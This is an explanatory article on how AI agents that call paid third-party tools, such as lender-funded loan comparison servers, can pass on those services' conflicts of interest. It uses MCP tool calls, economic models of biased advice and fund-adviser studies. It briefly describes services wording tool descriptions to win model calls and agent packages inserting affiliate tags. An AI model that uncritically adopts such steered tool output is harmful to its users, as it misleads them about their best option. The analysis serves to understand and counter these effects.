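# Inherited conflicts of interest when AI agents delegate to third-party tools and advisers

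## What it means for an AI agent to inherit a conflict of interest

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks for a user, often by calling services that other companies run, such as a comparison site, a shopping catalogue, a fund recommender or another AI. Someone who advises or acts for a person has a conflict of interest if they gain from a choice that may be worse for that person. If sellers pay one of these services to favour their products, the agent can inherit the service's conflict and give advice that favours those sellers, even though neither the agent nor the company behind it earns anything from the sale.

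Suppose a person asks an agent to find a $25,000 loan to pay off credit card debt. The agent's model doesn't have current interest rates, so the agent queries a comparison service that lenders pay for each borrower it sends them. The service puts loans from higher-paying lenders nearer the top. The agent treats the order as a sign of quality and recommends the first loan. Although the agent works for the borrower, its recommendation depends on a service that works at least partly for the lenders. The agent's operator, the company that runs the agent and sets its instructions, may not know that these payments affected the recommendation.

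Similar products already exist. The borrower's request above comes from SecureLend's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the documentation for its loan-comparison service, which works inside ChatGPT and Claude. SecureLend states in *What is a financial MCP server?* that lenders who use its loan-processing software get "priority placement", so their loans appear first when borrowers search through either assistant. Larger firms have also connected loan shopping to AI assistants. Experian (2026) launched personal-loan shopping inside ChatGPT in June, with offers from its network of lending partners, and did not state in the announcement how those partners pay it. LendingTree released a plugin in August that sends users to its own marketplace, according to PYMNTS's *LendingTree Connects ChatGPT Conversations to Its Financial Services Marketplace*.

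### How a tool call works

Agents reach many of these services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic released in late 2024. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server, which describes the service's tools in a fixed format so that any agent supporting the standard can call them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all support MCP, according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that now hosts the standard. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project's July release announcement, reports close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits.

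The steps below follow OpenAI's *Function calling*, a guide for developers, with the loan request filled in.

1. The application that runs the agent sends the model the user's request together with a list of tools. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which sets out the arguments the tool accepts. Under MCP the called service supplies all of these.
2. The model picks a tool, here one named compare_personal_loans, and fills in the arguments from the conversation: the amount, the purpose, the credit score.
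3. The application sends the call to the service, which runs its own programs to answer it. SecureLend's server passes the query to a back end with connections to more than 200 lenders.
4. The service sends back a result, the tool return, and the application adds it to the text that the model reads.
5. The model writes its answer or makes another call. SecureLend also offers tools that submit an application to one lender or to several at once, with the user's consent, so a single conversation can run from comparing loans to applying for one.

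The tool's description and the output it returns both come from the called service, and the model reads them alongside the user's and operator's messages. OpenAI places tool descriptions in the system message, the block of standing instructions at the start of the model's input. A lender-funded service therefore writes part of that input before the model chooses which service to call.

Model Context Protocol has no dedicated place for a service to disclose who pays it, so a service that wants to do so must use its own data format or write the disclosure into the text. The protocol's standard annotations on returned content cover its intended audience, its priority and the time of its last change. Tools also have annotations, which are optional hints about their behaviour, such as whether a tool only reads data, but under the specification developers should distrust these unless they come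 from a trusted server. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) points out that disclosure rules assume a person sees the advertisement next to its label, whereas when an agent uses the service, the model decides whether either one reaches the user.

### Where payment enters

Money can influence the outcome before the agent sees any loans. A service that earns a fee per borrower has a reason to word its description so that models call it more often than its rivals. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines*, its rules for add-ons to ChatGPT, forbid descriptions that push the model to prefer one plugin over another. They also forbid plugins from serving advertisements, but they have no clause on commissions or on how a comparison service orders its listings. Selection also happens earlier, when a user or an operator decides which services to connect, because an agent with only one loan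 tool will call that tool regardless of who funds it.

A conflict of interest can also affect which products a service lists. Engine by MoneyLion, a loan-offer platform, warns in its *Appendix B* that compensation may influence "the selection, appearance, and order of appearance of offers", and that the offers will not include every product on the market. Omission is the hardest of these influences for an agent to correct. An agent that distrusts a ranking can re-sort the loans by interest rate, but it cannot re-sort a loan that the service left out. It would need a second source to discover the omission, and that source may omit the same lender for the same reason.

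A conflict of interest can also affect how a tool ranks and describes options. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) gives examples from comparison sites in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024). Some sites mark an option as "featured" because its provider paid for the position. Others ask users about their needs and then present whichever product pays the site most as a "match". In one example, a lender pays a site only if it delivers at least 1,000 applications within 14 days, so on day 13 the site steers more people to that lender, whether or not its loans suit them. An agent that queried the site on days 12 and 13 would get different rankings of the same loans and have no way to tell why.

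Several of the CFPB's examples, such as livelier design or fewer clicks to the preferred product, are aimed at people looking at a screen. They have much less effect on a model reading plain text, but order, labels and wording still reach the model unchanged.

Finally, a service can be paid through the links it provides. A link may carry a code that credits the service with the sale, or it may go first through an address on the service's own site, which hides the destination until someone opens it. Most of the advertising links that Pouryousef and colleagues found hid their destination. This kind of payment need not change the ranking, since the service may earn something on whichever product the user picks, but it gives the service a reason to drop sellers who pay nothing for referrals. Some loan sites are lead generators, which collect applicants' details and sell them to lenders, sometimes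 to the highest bidder. An agent that fills in such a site's form gives the site its user's data and lets it choose the lender.

### Forms of payment

A commission is a payment to an adviser or intermediary that depends on which product the customer buys. Juno, a loan site for students, explains in *How We Make Money* that lenders pay it a fee when a member takes out a loan. The fee is a small fraction of the loan amount and may vary by lender and product. Juno therefore earns more when a member borrows more, and may earn more from one lender than another on loans of the same size. Other sites are paid for each click or application, so they have an incentive to attract these even when no loan follows.

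An affiliate link contains an identifier that earns the link's publisher a commission on any resulting sale. Pouryousef and colleagues found software packages for agents whose code adds the developer's own Amazon tag to product links. They also describe a server, wem3.ai, that sends links from the affiliate network Awin through a redirect on its own address. They note that the server might have returned the same products without the commission.

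In sponsored placement, a seller pays to have an item shown or favoured. The same study describes a shopping server that lists a paid product first and marks it "[Sponsored]", a label the model can at least act on. Such advertising was still uncommon in November 2026. The researchers found signs of it that month on fewer than one in a hundred of the open MCP servers they reached, a figure they treat as a lower bound.

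No outside company pays a service to promote its own products. The CFPB describes a credit-card comparison site whose operator issues its own card and lists it among the others. The operator gains from the sale itself, so a rule that only requires a service to say who pays it would miss the conflict.

### Whose conflict it is

Money can reach the agent's operator, the called service or both, and the available remedies differ.

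OpenAI is an operator that advertisers pay. It began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults on its free and cheapest paid plans in the United States, and had extended them to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by August. *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) states that the advertisements are labelled, are separate from the answer and do not influence it. If that separation failed, the conflict would be OpenAI's own, and OpenAI could end it by changing its system or giving up the revenue.

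In the loan scenario, the agent's operator has no such revenue to give up. Ordinary checks on an AI company's own incentives will not find this purely inherited conflict, because no sponsor appears in the agent's instructions or the operator's accounts. The operator can stop using the service, have the agent consult a second one, or demand to know which lenders pay and how much, but it has to suspect a problem first.

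Engine by MoneyLion shows how the two can combine. The company discloses that it "and its partners" receive compensation for the offers on its platform. If an agent's operator became a partner and took a share, it would have the same reason as the platform to favour lenders that pay well, and much less reason to question the ranking. The two can also combine without any such agreement. On a free ChatGPT account, one set of companies may pay OpenAI for advertisements while another pays the loan plugin that supplies the answer. OpenAI's separation of advertisements from answers does not affect the plugin's ranking, which is part of the material used for the answer.

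### Conflicts, errors and fraud

A conflict of interest depends on incentives, so it can exist even when every recommendation is sound. Juno says it aims to recommend the lenders with the best overall value for borrowers. Even if it does, the fee that varies by lender is still a conflict of interest, because it gives the company a reason to recommend other lenders.

An honest error can harm the borrower as much as deliberate steering. A comparison service may return last week's interest rate, or a bug may drop every credit union from its results. One bad answer seldom shows whether the cause is error or steering. Over many queries, steering favours the lenders that pay more, a pattern that errors would not be expected to follow. But an error can also lean consistently in one direction, as the credit-union bug would, so a lopsided list proves little until someone compares it with the payments.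 The calling agent usually cannot make that comparison because it does not see the fees.

Fraud involves deliberate deceit, which a conflict of interest does not require. LendEDU, a US site that compared student loans and other financial products, told visitors that advertisers' payments did not affect its information. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the site sold higher rankings and ratings and posted fake positive reviews of itself. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, emails between staff and advertisers tied an advertiser's rank to what it paid per click. LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000. The order forbids the company to misrepresent how payment affects its rankings, but it does not forbid paid rankings. A site that sold its top positions and told visitors so would still have a conflict of interest, but it would not be deceiving them.

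The CFPB took a stricter view in its 2024 circular. It argued that steering for pay can itself break the law, as an abusive practice, where consumers reasonably rely on a site to act in their interests. Under this reading, some services could break the law without ever making a false statement. The agency withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, according to the NCLC consumer-law library entry *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024–01*, but the withdrawal did not change the statute.

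US law has two main standards for investment advice from advisers with conflicts. A fiduciary duty is a legal duty of care and loyalty to the client, and for US investment advisers it covers the whole relationship. A best-interest standard applies to a recommendation. One example is Regulation Best Interest, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for brokers, which permits commissions under certain conditions. These standards matter for an agent that calls a fund recommender. The agent looking for a personal loan falls under consumer-finance law instead.

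## What economic theory says about paid advice passed along a chain

In an invented example of the loan search, loan A is worth 100 to the borrower and pays the comparison service a commission of 5. Loan B is worth 92 and pays 30. Loan C is worth 110 and pays nothing, so the service leaves it out. The service ranks the other two by a score equal to the loan's value to the borrower plus 0.4 times the commission.

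| Loan | Value to borrower | Commission | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 5 | 102 | Second |
| B | 92 | 30 | 104 | First |
| C | 110 | 0 | 110, if listed | Not listed |

An agent that takes the first result leaves its user 18 worse off than the best loan on the market would. Steering the agent to B instead of A accounts for 8 of that, and omitting C, which leaves A as the best loan listed, accounts for the other 10.

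The agent can undo the steering if it has enough information. Suppose the service returns its scores, and the agent knows the commissions and the weight of 0.4. It subtracts 12 from B's score and 2 from A's, gets 92 and 100, and recommends A. It doesn't need the exact weight, because the scores differ by 2 and the commissions by 25, so A is the better loan for any weight above 0.08. If the service returns only a ranking, the agent learns only that A is not better than B by more than 10. But if the service were honest, and its scores of 104 for B and 102 for A were the loans' true values, an agent that made the same subtraction would pick the worse loan.

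Subtraction cannot bring back loan C. C would rank first even under the service's own formula, so an auditor who checked only the formula would miss the larger of the two losses.

Another family of economic models covers advisers who can withhold information but cannot lie. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In them, an adviser's silence can suggest that the withheld information is bad. A buyer who knows that a seller has an inspection report but won't show it assumes the worst, so sellers with decent reports show them. That pressure doesn't help with loan C, because the agent doesn't know the loan exists and the service gains nothing by proving that it is good. A 2022 model by Majid Mahzoon extends concealment to a chain in which every participant can withhold some of what it receives. The analysis can focus on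 outcomes in which only the first participant conceals anything. In the loan search, the first participant is the service, and an honest agent further along has no information it could use to restore the missing loan.

### Why a service gives commissions any weight

The 0.4 is arbitrary, but Inderst and Ottaviani (2012), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, model where such a weight comes from. Two firms sell rival products through an adviser, who privately learns the probability *q* that product A suits the customer better than product B. The adviser collects a commission, *f*(A) or *f*(B), from whichever firm makes the sale. The adviser also gains an amount *w* if the customer ends up with the suitable product. This *w* could stand for a fine avoided, for future business, or for a doctor's concern for a patient. The adviser recommends A when

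*q* ≥ 1/2 − (*f*(A) − *f*(B)) / 2*w*

With equal commissions, the adviser recommends whichever product is more likely to suit. With the loan example's commissions of 5 for A and 30 for B, an adviser with a *w* of 100 recommends A only if it is at least 62.5% likely to be the better match. If *w* falls to 50, the threshold rises to 75%, and at 25 the adviser almost always recommends B.

Only the difference between the commissions matters here. Firms with equal costs end up paying equal commissions, and the advice is then balanced however large the payments are. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from an MIT course on game theory, presents a related result, which it credits to Chakraborty and Harbaugh. A seller who earns the same from either of two goods can credibly tell a buyer which one is better, and in the lecture's example this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. But the seller can't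 credibly advise the buyer on whether to buy at all. By the same logic, a loan site that charged every lender the same fee could rank loans honestly and still have a reason to talk people into borrowing.

In the model, a hidden kickback wins a firm more recommendations without lowering the price it can charge, whereas a disclosed one makes customers discount the recommendation and pay less for the product. Disclosure therefore always lowers commissions, but it doesn't always improve the allocation. The firm with lower costs has the bigger margin and pays the higher commission, which moves customers towards the product that is cheaper to supply, and disclosure cuts this firm's commission the most. When *w* is high, the lower-cost firm already sells too little without disclosure, and disclosure makes that worse. When *w* is low, it sells too much, and disclosure helps. Ottaviani described this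 second case to Kellogg Insight in *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, saying that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter.

A service that agents call is probably closer to that second case than a human broker is. The borrower may never learn the service's name and so be unable to complain about it or avoid it next time, although an operator that kept records could do both. The argument against disclosure also deserves less weight because the efficiency that Inderst and Ottaviani measure counts the firms' costs along with the customer's benefit, and in their model the firms set prices that leave the customer with none of the gain. An agent that works only for the borrower has little reason to preserve that kind of efficiency.

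### How much a biased adviser can convey

So far the service has only had to choose between two products. Often it has to recommend an amount, such as how much to borrow, and then the conflict also makes its advice to the borrower less precise.

Suppose the right loan for a borrower is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $50,000. The service can work out the right amount from the borrower's details, but it wants each borrower to take $5,000 more because lenders pay it a fraction of the sum borrowed. If borrowers took its figures literally, it would add $5,000 to each one. Borrowers who knew this would subtract $5,000, the service would then add more, and borrowers would soon learn nothing from exact figures.

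*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that in every equilibrium the adviser reveals only which of several ranges contains the truth. An equilibrium is a combination of strategies in which neither side gains by changing its own. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrected incorrect statements in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

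For losses that grow with the square of the error, Wolitzky gives a formula for where the ranges end. On a scale from 0 to 1, with the adviser's bias written as *b*,

next cutoff = 2 × current cutoff − previous cutoff + 4*b*

In the loan example *b* is 0.1, and the most informative solution has a single cutoff at 0.3, or $15,000. The service can credibly say only whether the borrower needs more or less than that. The borrower takes the middle of the reported range, $7,500 or $32,500. If the borrower needs exactly $15,000, the service would prefer a loan of $20,000, which is equally far from those two amounts, so it has no reason to misreport. Once the bias reaches $12,500, the service can't convey anything.

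A borrower who gets no advice and takes $25,000 is off by about $14,400 (the root-mean-square error). With the two ranges, the error falls to about $8,800. A borrower who believed the service's inflated figure would be off by only $5,000.

So in this example, well-founded distrust hurts the borrower more than the bias does. That holds only while the bias is modest, since beyond about $14,400 a borrower would do better to ignore the service than to believe it. A receiver who can commit to a rule in advance can do better than either. According to Wolitzky, the best such rule here lets the adviser choose freely up to a ceiling. In the loan example the ceiling is $45,000, which reduces the error to about $4,700. People find it hard to bind themselves like this, but an operator can write the ceiling into an AI agent's code, so in this respect the agent could do better than the receiver in the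 standard model.

Laboratory tests mostly support the theory. In *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games*, senders conveyed less as their interests diverged from the receivers', as predicted, but their messages were consistently more informative than the equilibrium allows. It would be risky to expect a ranking program tuned for revenue to be as informative.

### Adding an honest agent in the middle

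Adding an agent turns this two-party problem into a chain. *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies messages that can reach the final decision-maker only through intermediaries, each of whom may want to influence the decision. When every participant uses a pure strategy, always responding to the same message in the same way, intermediaries cannot improve the information that gets through, and their order makes no difference.

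An intermediary passes on a message faithfully only if it wouldn't prefer the receiver to act on a different one. With the squared losses used above, its own bias must be no more than half the distance between the two resulting actions. The loan amounts of $7,500 and $32,500 are $25,000 apart, so an intermediary that wanted people to borrow up to $12,500 too much would still pass on "under $15,000". One with a larger bias would always report "over $15,000", and the information would be lost.

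An agent with no stake in the loan easily meets the condition. In this formal version of an inherited conflict, the agent adds no distortion of its own, but the user still gets only the two ranges that the paid service was willing to reveal.

An intermediary can do better than this when chance is involved. *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction as the expert* (Mechtenberg and Münster, 2012) gives an example. The truth is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and the expert wants the decision-maker to choose a number somewhat more than half a point too high. An expert who reports directly can credibly convey only whether the truth is 0, because with finer reports an expert who sees 0 would report 1. The paper then adds a mediator who may be honest or biased upwards, and only the mediator knows which. A biased mediator turns a report of 0 into 1, and a report of 1 into "2 or 3". An expert who sees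 0 no longer wants to report 1, since the mediator might inflate it into something too high even for the expert. The expert therefore reports more candidly, which more than makes up for the mediator's distortions. If the mediator is honest with probability 0.8, the decision-maker's expected squared error falls from 0.50 to about 0.27.

*Communication via a strategic mediator* (Ivanov, 2010) shows that, whatever the expert's bias, there is a self-interested mediator who serves the decision-maker as well as the best neutral communication system could. Mechtenberg and Münster describe this mediator as biased in the opposite direction to the expert. By their account, a mediator who is unbiased, or who shares the expert's bias to a lesser degree, cannot improve on direct communication. For loans, the helpful agent would lean towards borrowing too little.

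Random noise can also improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) cites Myerson's example of a carrier pigeon that arrives only half the time and makes communication possible where a reliable messenger would not. In the paper's own model, the channel sometimes replaces the message with a random one, and a small amount of this noise leaves both sides better off for almost every level of bias.

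In all of these models, the noise helps because the adviser expects it and changes its reports. A comparison service that applies one ranking formula to every caller won't become more candid because one agent is unpredictable, so that agent's random errors don't protect its user.

### What the receiver is supposed to know

These models assume that the receiver knows a lot about the adviser's bias. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows exactly how far the adviser's interests diverge from their own. In Inderst and Ottaviani's, customers can't see a hidden commission, but they understand the market well enough to infer what each firm pays and discount the advice correctly. Ambrus and colleagues assume that everyone knows the bias of every link in the chain. Their *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011) relaxes this assumption in an example where the others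 are slightly unsure of an intermediary's bias, and the outcome barely changes.

An agent that calls a loan tool may not know that lenders pay the tool at all, which is a much bigger gap than slight uncertainty. Blume and colleagues review the closest models. In Morgan and Stocken's, the receiver doesn't know whether the adviser is biased, and can fully believe an unbiased adviser only when the true value is low. A recommendation for a small loan would be credible, because a service paid by loan size has no reason to make it, while a recommendation for a large loan would remain suspect. In another group of models, some receivers take messages at face value. An agent that treats a tool's output as data, like a weather reading, is that kind of receiver.

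When an agent relies on a broker, a borrower who would discount the broker's pitch sees only the agent's recommendation. The borrower may correctly believe that the agent earns nothing from it, and so fail to discount the broker's advice behind it. None of the three models includes a receiver who doesn't know that the paid adviser exists.

An operator has an advantage over the single customer in the models. It can send a service thousands of requests that differ in one detail and, if it can find out the commissions, compare them with the rankings. This could reveal a weight like the 0.4 in the example, but it would not reveal loan C.

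### Asking several services

The obvious remedy is a second opinion, or a third. Suppose that each of three services wrongly puts B above A with probability 0.3, and that their errors are independent. A majority errs when exactly two of them do or all three do:

3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

This improvement is useful, but it depends on the services erring independently. If the same lender pays all three and they err together, the majority errs with probability 0.3, the same as a single service. If they share an error source half the time and err independently otherwise, the majority errs with probability 0.258. Voting increases the probability of error when steering makes each service err more often than not. If each errs with probability 0.6, a majority of three independent services errs with probability 0.648.

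Shared payment distorts the agent's confidence more than it reduces its accuracy. When three independent services agree, the chance that they are all wrong is about 7%. When the same party pays all three, they always agree, and the chance is still 30%. An agent that mistakes the second case for the first will present a steered recommendation as well confirmed.

Consulting more services, even ones paid by different companies, won't reveal loan C either if each lists only loans that pay a commission. To find it, the agent would need a source funded another way, such as a public register or a subscription service.

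Theory offers something better than a vote when the advisers' interests differ in kind. Wolitzky presents Battaglini's result on advice with more than one dimension. Suppose one service gains from larger loans and another from longer repayment terms. The agent can trust the first on the term and the second on the amount, because neither has a stake in the question it is answering. In principle, the agent can learn the whole truth this way, however strong the biases. The method fails if both biases point the same way, as they would if one lender paid both services for the same thing. Ambrus and Takahashi later showed that full recovery of the truth also fails under small errors when the range of possible answers is limited, as it is for real loans. The result is therefore more useful as a guide to choosing sources than as a guarantee.

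Even advisers with the same strong bias can be useful when they report in parallel. In an appendix example by Ambrus and colleagues, a single intermediary with a bias of 0.8 blocks the message that separates the two ranges. Two such intermediaries can pass it on if the receiver punishes any disagreement between them by choosing an action that both dislike. A loan agent could do the equivalent by recommending no loan whenever the services disagree. That threat works only if the services know about it and don't coordinate, and they have the motive and the means to coordinate when the same party pays them both.

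### The chain as conditional steps

For a bias to reach the user, four things have to happen, each given the ones before it:

1. The agent calls a paid service.
2. The service's return is biased for this request, through its order, its wording or a missing product.
3. The agent adopts the biased result in its own recommendation.
4. The user accepts the recommendation.

The probability that a request ends in a distorted choice is the product of the four probabilities. With invented values of 0.6, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, it is 0.168. If each distorted choice costs the user 8, the gap between loans A and B, the average cost is about 1.3 per request. Halving any one of the four probabilities halves that cost, so by this arithmetic calling fewer paid services helps as much as having the agent reject more biased results, if the proportional reduction is the same.

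The conditions matter when measuring the steps. For the third step, the relevant figure is how often an agent follows tool returns when they are biased, not how often it follows them in general. Experimenters can measure this by planting a known bias. The fourth step depends on the third, because a user may accept a loan more readily from an agent that explains the choice well, and a language model can write a good explanation for loan B.

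Omission changes the third step. With C missing, the agent has nothing to reject, so the probability of adoption is close to 1. If the other values stay the same, the product rises from 0.168 to 0.24. Even an agent that corrects the ranking perfectly now loses 10 per case, the gap between A and C. The average loss is 2.4 per request, nearly twice the loss from steering.

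## Evidence from human advisers: commissions and borrowed model portfolios

For decades, fund companies and banks have paid human advisers to sell their products, and US funds must report many of these payments. Economists have compared the reports with what clients bought and how those investments performed. Their results give some idea of how strongly payments bias advice and how readily a second adviser who relies on that advice passes the bias on.

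### What commissions do to recommendations

When an American buys a mutual fund through a broker, the fund often takes a sales charge, called a load, and passes part of it to the broker. Some fund companies also share their continuing fee revenue with brokers. In *What Do Consumers' Fund Flows Maximize?* (2013), Christoffersen, Evans and Musto compared these payments with the money investors put into each fund between 1993 and 2009. Their data came from the funds' SEC filings, according to Investment Executive. Funds that paid brokers more took in more money, particularly when the broker did not belong to the fund's group, according to the abstract in The Evidence-Based Investor.

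Funds that passed on more of the load also did worse afterwards, by roughly half a percentage point over the next year for each percentage point paid to an outside broker. Revenue sharing did not predict poor performance. A load pays the broker at the time of sale, while a revenue share lasts only as long as the client keeps the fund, which gives the broker some reason to pick a fund the client won't regret buying. The fees that loan sites collect per click, application or completed loan work more like a load. The fund results are correlations, however, and a manager whose fund doesn't sell on merit may have to pay brokers more.

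Egan found a cleaner comparison among reverse convertibles, which are bonds that pay a fixed rate of interest but repay the investor in shares instead of the original sum if the price of a particular share falls far enough. According to Alpha Architect (2020), Egan's data cover one-year bonds issued in the United States from 2008 to 2012, for which the issuer paid the broker. Cheap and expensive versions of otherwise identical bonds were often on sale at the same time, and investors bought more of the expensive ones. In an early draft of *Brokers vs. Retail Investors*, Egan (2014) reported that brokers earned a fee 1.12 percentage points higher on the expensive version.

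No client is better off with the more expensive version of the same bond, so a broker can't defend selling it with the usual argument that a costly product suited the client. Egan's *Brokers versus Retail Investors* (2019) explains the purchases with a model in which brokers choose which bonds each customer sees. Customers who find it hard to search for themselves never learn of the cheaper bond, much as an AI agent never learns of a loan that a comparison service leaves out. However, reverse convertibles are complicated and make up a small part of the market, so the result may not carry over to products that customers can easily compare.

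For *The Market for Financial Advice: An Audit Study* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained people posing as clients on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area. Some of the clients held funds that had recently done well and wanted to buy more funds like them, which generates sales. Others held a diversified portfolio of cheap index funds, which earns an adviser little. Advisers encouraged the first group to keep chasing returns and pushed even the second group towards actively managed funds with higher fees. The researchers varied the clients' portfolios but not the advisers' pay, so the visits can't show whether an adviser was motivated by pay or sincerely believed in active funds.

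Burke, Hung and colleagues (2015) reviewed this literature for the US Department of Labor in *Impacts of Conflicts of Interest in the Financial Services Industry*. They concluded that advisers act opportunistically at their clients' expense. They added that most of the studies can't account for differences between people who seek advice and people who don't, or for benefits such as reassurance that don't appear in returns.

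### Advisers who borrow a portfolio

In all of these studies, the person giving the advice also collects the payment. An adviser who uses a model portfolio is closer to the position of an AI agent that calls an outside service. A model portfolio is a list of funds, with a percentage for each, that a fund company or investment strategist supplies to financial advisers. The provider sends new trading instructions when it changes the list. The adviser places the trades in clients' accounts and may alter or ignore the list. The provider knows nothing about the individual clients.

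Strategists usually have no funds of their own and charge between 0.10% and 0.50% a year for their models, according to *Advising the Advisors* (Brogaard, Gerasimova and Liu, 2021). Fund companies usually charge nothing, because they earn management fees when their models include their own funds. An independent adviser who uses such a model gets no share of those fees. The free portfolio saves the adviser a great deal of work, but that benefit doesn't depend on whose funds are in it.

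Seven in ten US advisers now use model portfolios, according to a survey in Morningstar's *2026 US Model Portfolio Landscape* (2026). Models from outside providers held $934 billion in March 2026, a third of it in BlackRock's models. Providers have to register funds with the SEC but not models, according to Margaria, Kephart and Al Twal's *2025 US Model Portfolio Landscape* (2025). Advisers who follow the models without changes tend to be younger and less experienced than those who build portfolios client by client, and often have fewer staff, according to Cerulli's *Advisors Leverage Model Portfolios to Move Upmarket* (2025). Advisers who outsource this way spend only about a tenth of their time on investments. The advisers most likely to use a model unchanged may therefore be among the least able to check it.

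An adviser who wants to remove some of a provider's products from a model portfolio may also need to be a much larger customer. Morningstar reports that Franklin Templeton will build a custom model for a firm that brings it $150 million within a year, but the minimum rises to $450 million if less than half of the portfolio is in Franklin Templeton funds. Capital Group asks for $150 million with at least 70% in its own funds, although it will negotiate.

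### Whether providers favour their own funds

Brogaard and colleagues studied 1,045 model portfolios from 94 companies between 2010 and 2020, looking only at passive exchange-traded funds (ETFs) that hold US shares. ETFs are bought and sold on a stock exchange, and passive ones track an index, so rival products are often close substitutes. The table compares the ETFs in these models from the provider's own group with those from other firms.

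| | Provider's own ETFs | Other firms' ETFs |
|---|---|---|
| Annual fee | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Return so far that year, relative to similar funds | +0.35% | +1.02% |
| Three-year performance rank (100 is best) | 52 | 58 |
| Effect of 0.01 points of extra fee on the odds that the provider adds the ETF | About +3% | About −1% |
| Return over the next year for ETFs kept in models, relative to similar funds | −0.47% | +0.60% |

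The fee gap is small, about $58 a year on $100,000. The provider's own ETFs also charged less than the 0.41% average for ETFs that no model included. On this evidence, clients got somewhat worse products, but still decent ones.

The effect of fees on selection is stronger evidence of steering. Providers favoured cheap ETFs when choosing among other firms' funds, as a careful buyer would, but favoured expensive ones among their own. By these estimates, a fee 0.10 points higher raises the odds that a provider adds its own ETF by about a third and lowers the odds that it adds a rival's by about a tenth. An honest mistake about the value of cheap funds would probably affect both groups in the same way.

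Providers were also slow to drop their own ETFs. The researchers counted 17 removals of providers' own ETFs and 324 of others. They had far fewer observations of own ETFs, but per observation, providers still removed their own about half as often. The draft also concludes that providers prefer their own poor performers, but the evidence for this is weaker. The estimated effect of past returns is tiny and loses statistical significance when the researchers use three-year returns.

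The later returns of a provider's own funds give no sign that it knew something good about them that past returns didn't reveal. After adjustment for movements in the whole market alone, the provider's own ETFs lagged the others in the models by 0.13 percentage points a month. After further adjustment for the kinds of shares each ETF held, the gap was 0.03 points. Much of the shortfall in the table may therefore reflect investment styles that did badly that decade.

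Brogaard and colleagues cite a similar finding by Cookson, Jenkinson, Jones and Martinez (2021) about investment platforms, the websites through which people buy funds. The platforms' recommendations favoured own-brand funds and funds that paid the platform a larger share of commission.

### Whether advisers follow the model

A biased model portfolio does harm only if advisers fail to correct it. Brogaard and colleagues found that an ETF took in at least 1.1 percentage points more new money a month, relative to its size, while at least one model recommended it. Flows into recommended ETFs also responded roughly a fifth less to fees and a quarter less to recent returns than flows into other ETFs. Some of the advisers seem to have relied on the provider's selection instead of doing their own checks.

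However, providers might pick ETFs that were about to become popular anyway. The researchers tested this using the collapse of F-Squared Investments, a strategist whose ETF strategy guided about $28.5 billion. The SEC charged the firm in December 2014 with advertising false performance figures, and its 19 models in the data disappeared over the following months. Although the ETFs in those models were not at fault, their flows in the six months after the closures were 6.35 percentage points lower than those of similar ETFs in other models. The effect seems to have been temporary, but it shows that advisers had been buying these ETFs because they were in the models.

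That result shows that advisers follow models, but the researchers did not test whether advisers follow a provider less when it recommends its own fund. The flow figures cover every investor in an ETF and combine providers' own ETFs with other firms', so they don't show how often advisers adopt a biased recommendation. The paper suggests that advisers may follow models because they can't judge them, want someone else to blame if the investments do badly, or can serve clients better with a model than without one.

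### The fund industry's reply

In InvestmentNews' *Boom in model portfolios slammed in new paper* (2022), a BlackRock spokesperson responded to the study by saying that the company acts as a fiduciary, that its models aim to control risk cost-effectively, and that its platform offers other managers' funds as well as its own.

Aaron Brown, a former managing director at the investment firm AQR, made a fuller defence in Bloomberg Opinion's *Wall Street's Model Portfolios Are Misunderstood*. Brown argued that every seller has this conflict, that providers disclose it, and that any adviser who doesn't realise that providers of free models make money somehow should find another profession. If BlackRock picks its own bond ETF, with a fee of 0.14%, over Vanguard's at 0.04%, Brown wrote, it presumably thinks its product is worth the difference. Brown also objected that the researchers judged the funds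 in a model one at a time instead of asking whether the whole portfolio met its goals.

The objection about method is fair, because an ETF with mediocre returns can still balance a portfolio, and the researchers did not measure how whole portfolios performed. But balance doesn't easily explain why providers would choose more expensive funds from their own range and cheaper ones from everyone else's. Brown also thought it unreasonable to expect a provider's own funds to beat the market, but the study's conclusion doesn't depend on that. The conclusion would have been considerably weaker if those funds had matched the alternatives.

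According to the Bloomberg Opinion column, BlackRock has no specific legal duties to the unaffiliated advisers who use its models. Protecting the client therefore falls to the adviser, who may have adopted the model to avoid examining funds.

Neiron, an executive at the competing ETF provider VanEck, told InvestorDaily's *Client first or profit play* that many managers in Australia use their model portfolios to fund their own new products, particularly after first placing the money with an outside fund. VanEck does not offer model portfolios there and would benefit if advisers distrusted them. The American data are loosely consistent with the complaint, since the providers' own ETFs were on average 2.6 years younger than the others.

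The industry's better argument is that models can cost less than the funds advisers would otherwise buy. According to Morningstar, the funds in an average model cost 0.35% a year at the end of 2025, compared with 0.61% for an average mutual fund in its cheapest share class. Neither figure includes the adviser's own fee. A client whose adviser switches from such mutual funds to a slightly biased model may still be better off.

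### Advisers inside retirement plans

US workplace retirement plans let researchers compare advisers who have a stake in the funds on offer with advisers who don't. In a 401(k) plan, an employer hires a recordkeeper to run the accounts, and workers choose from a menu of funds that often includes the recordkeeper's own. Some plans also provide an adviser, who may belong to the same corporate group as the recordkeeper.

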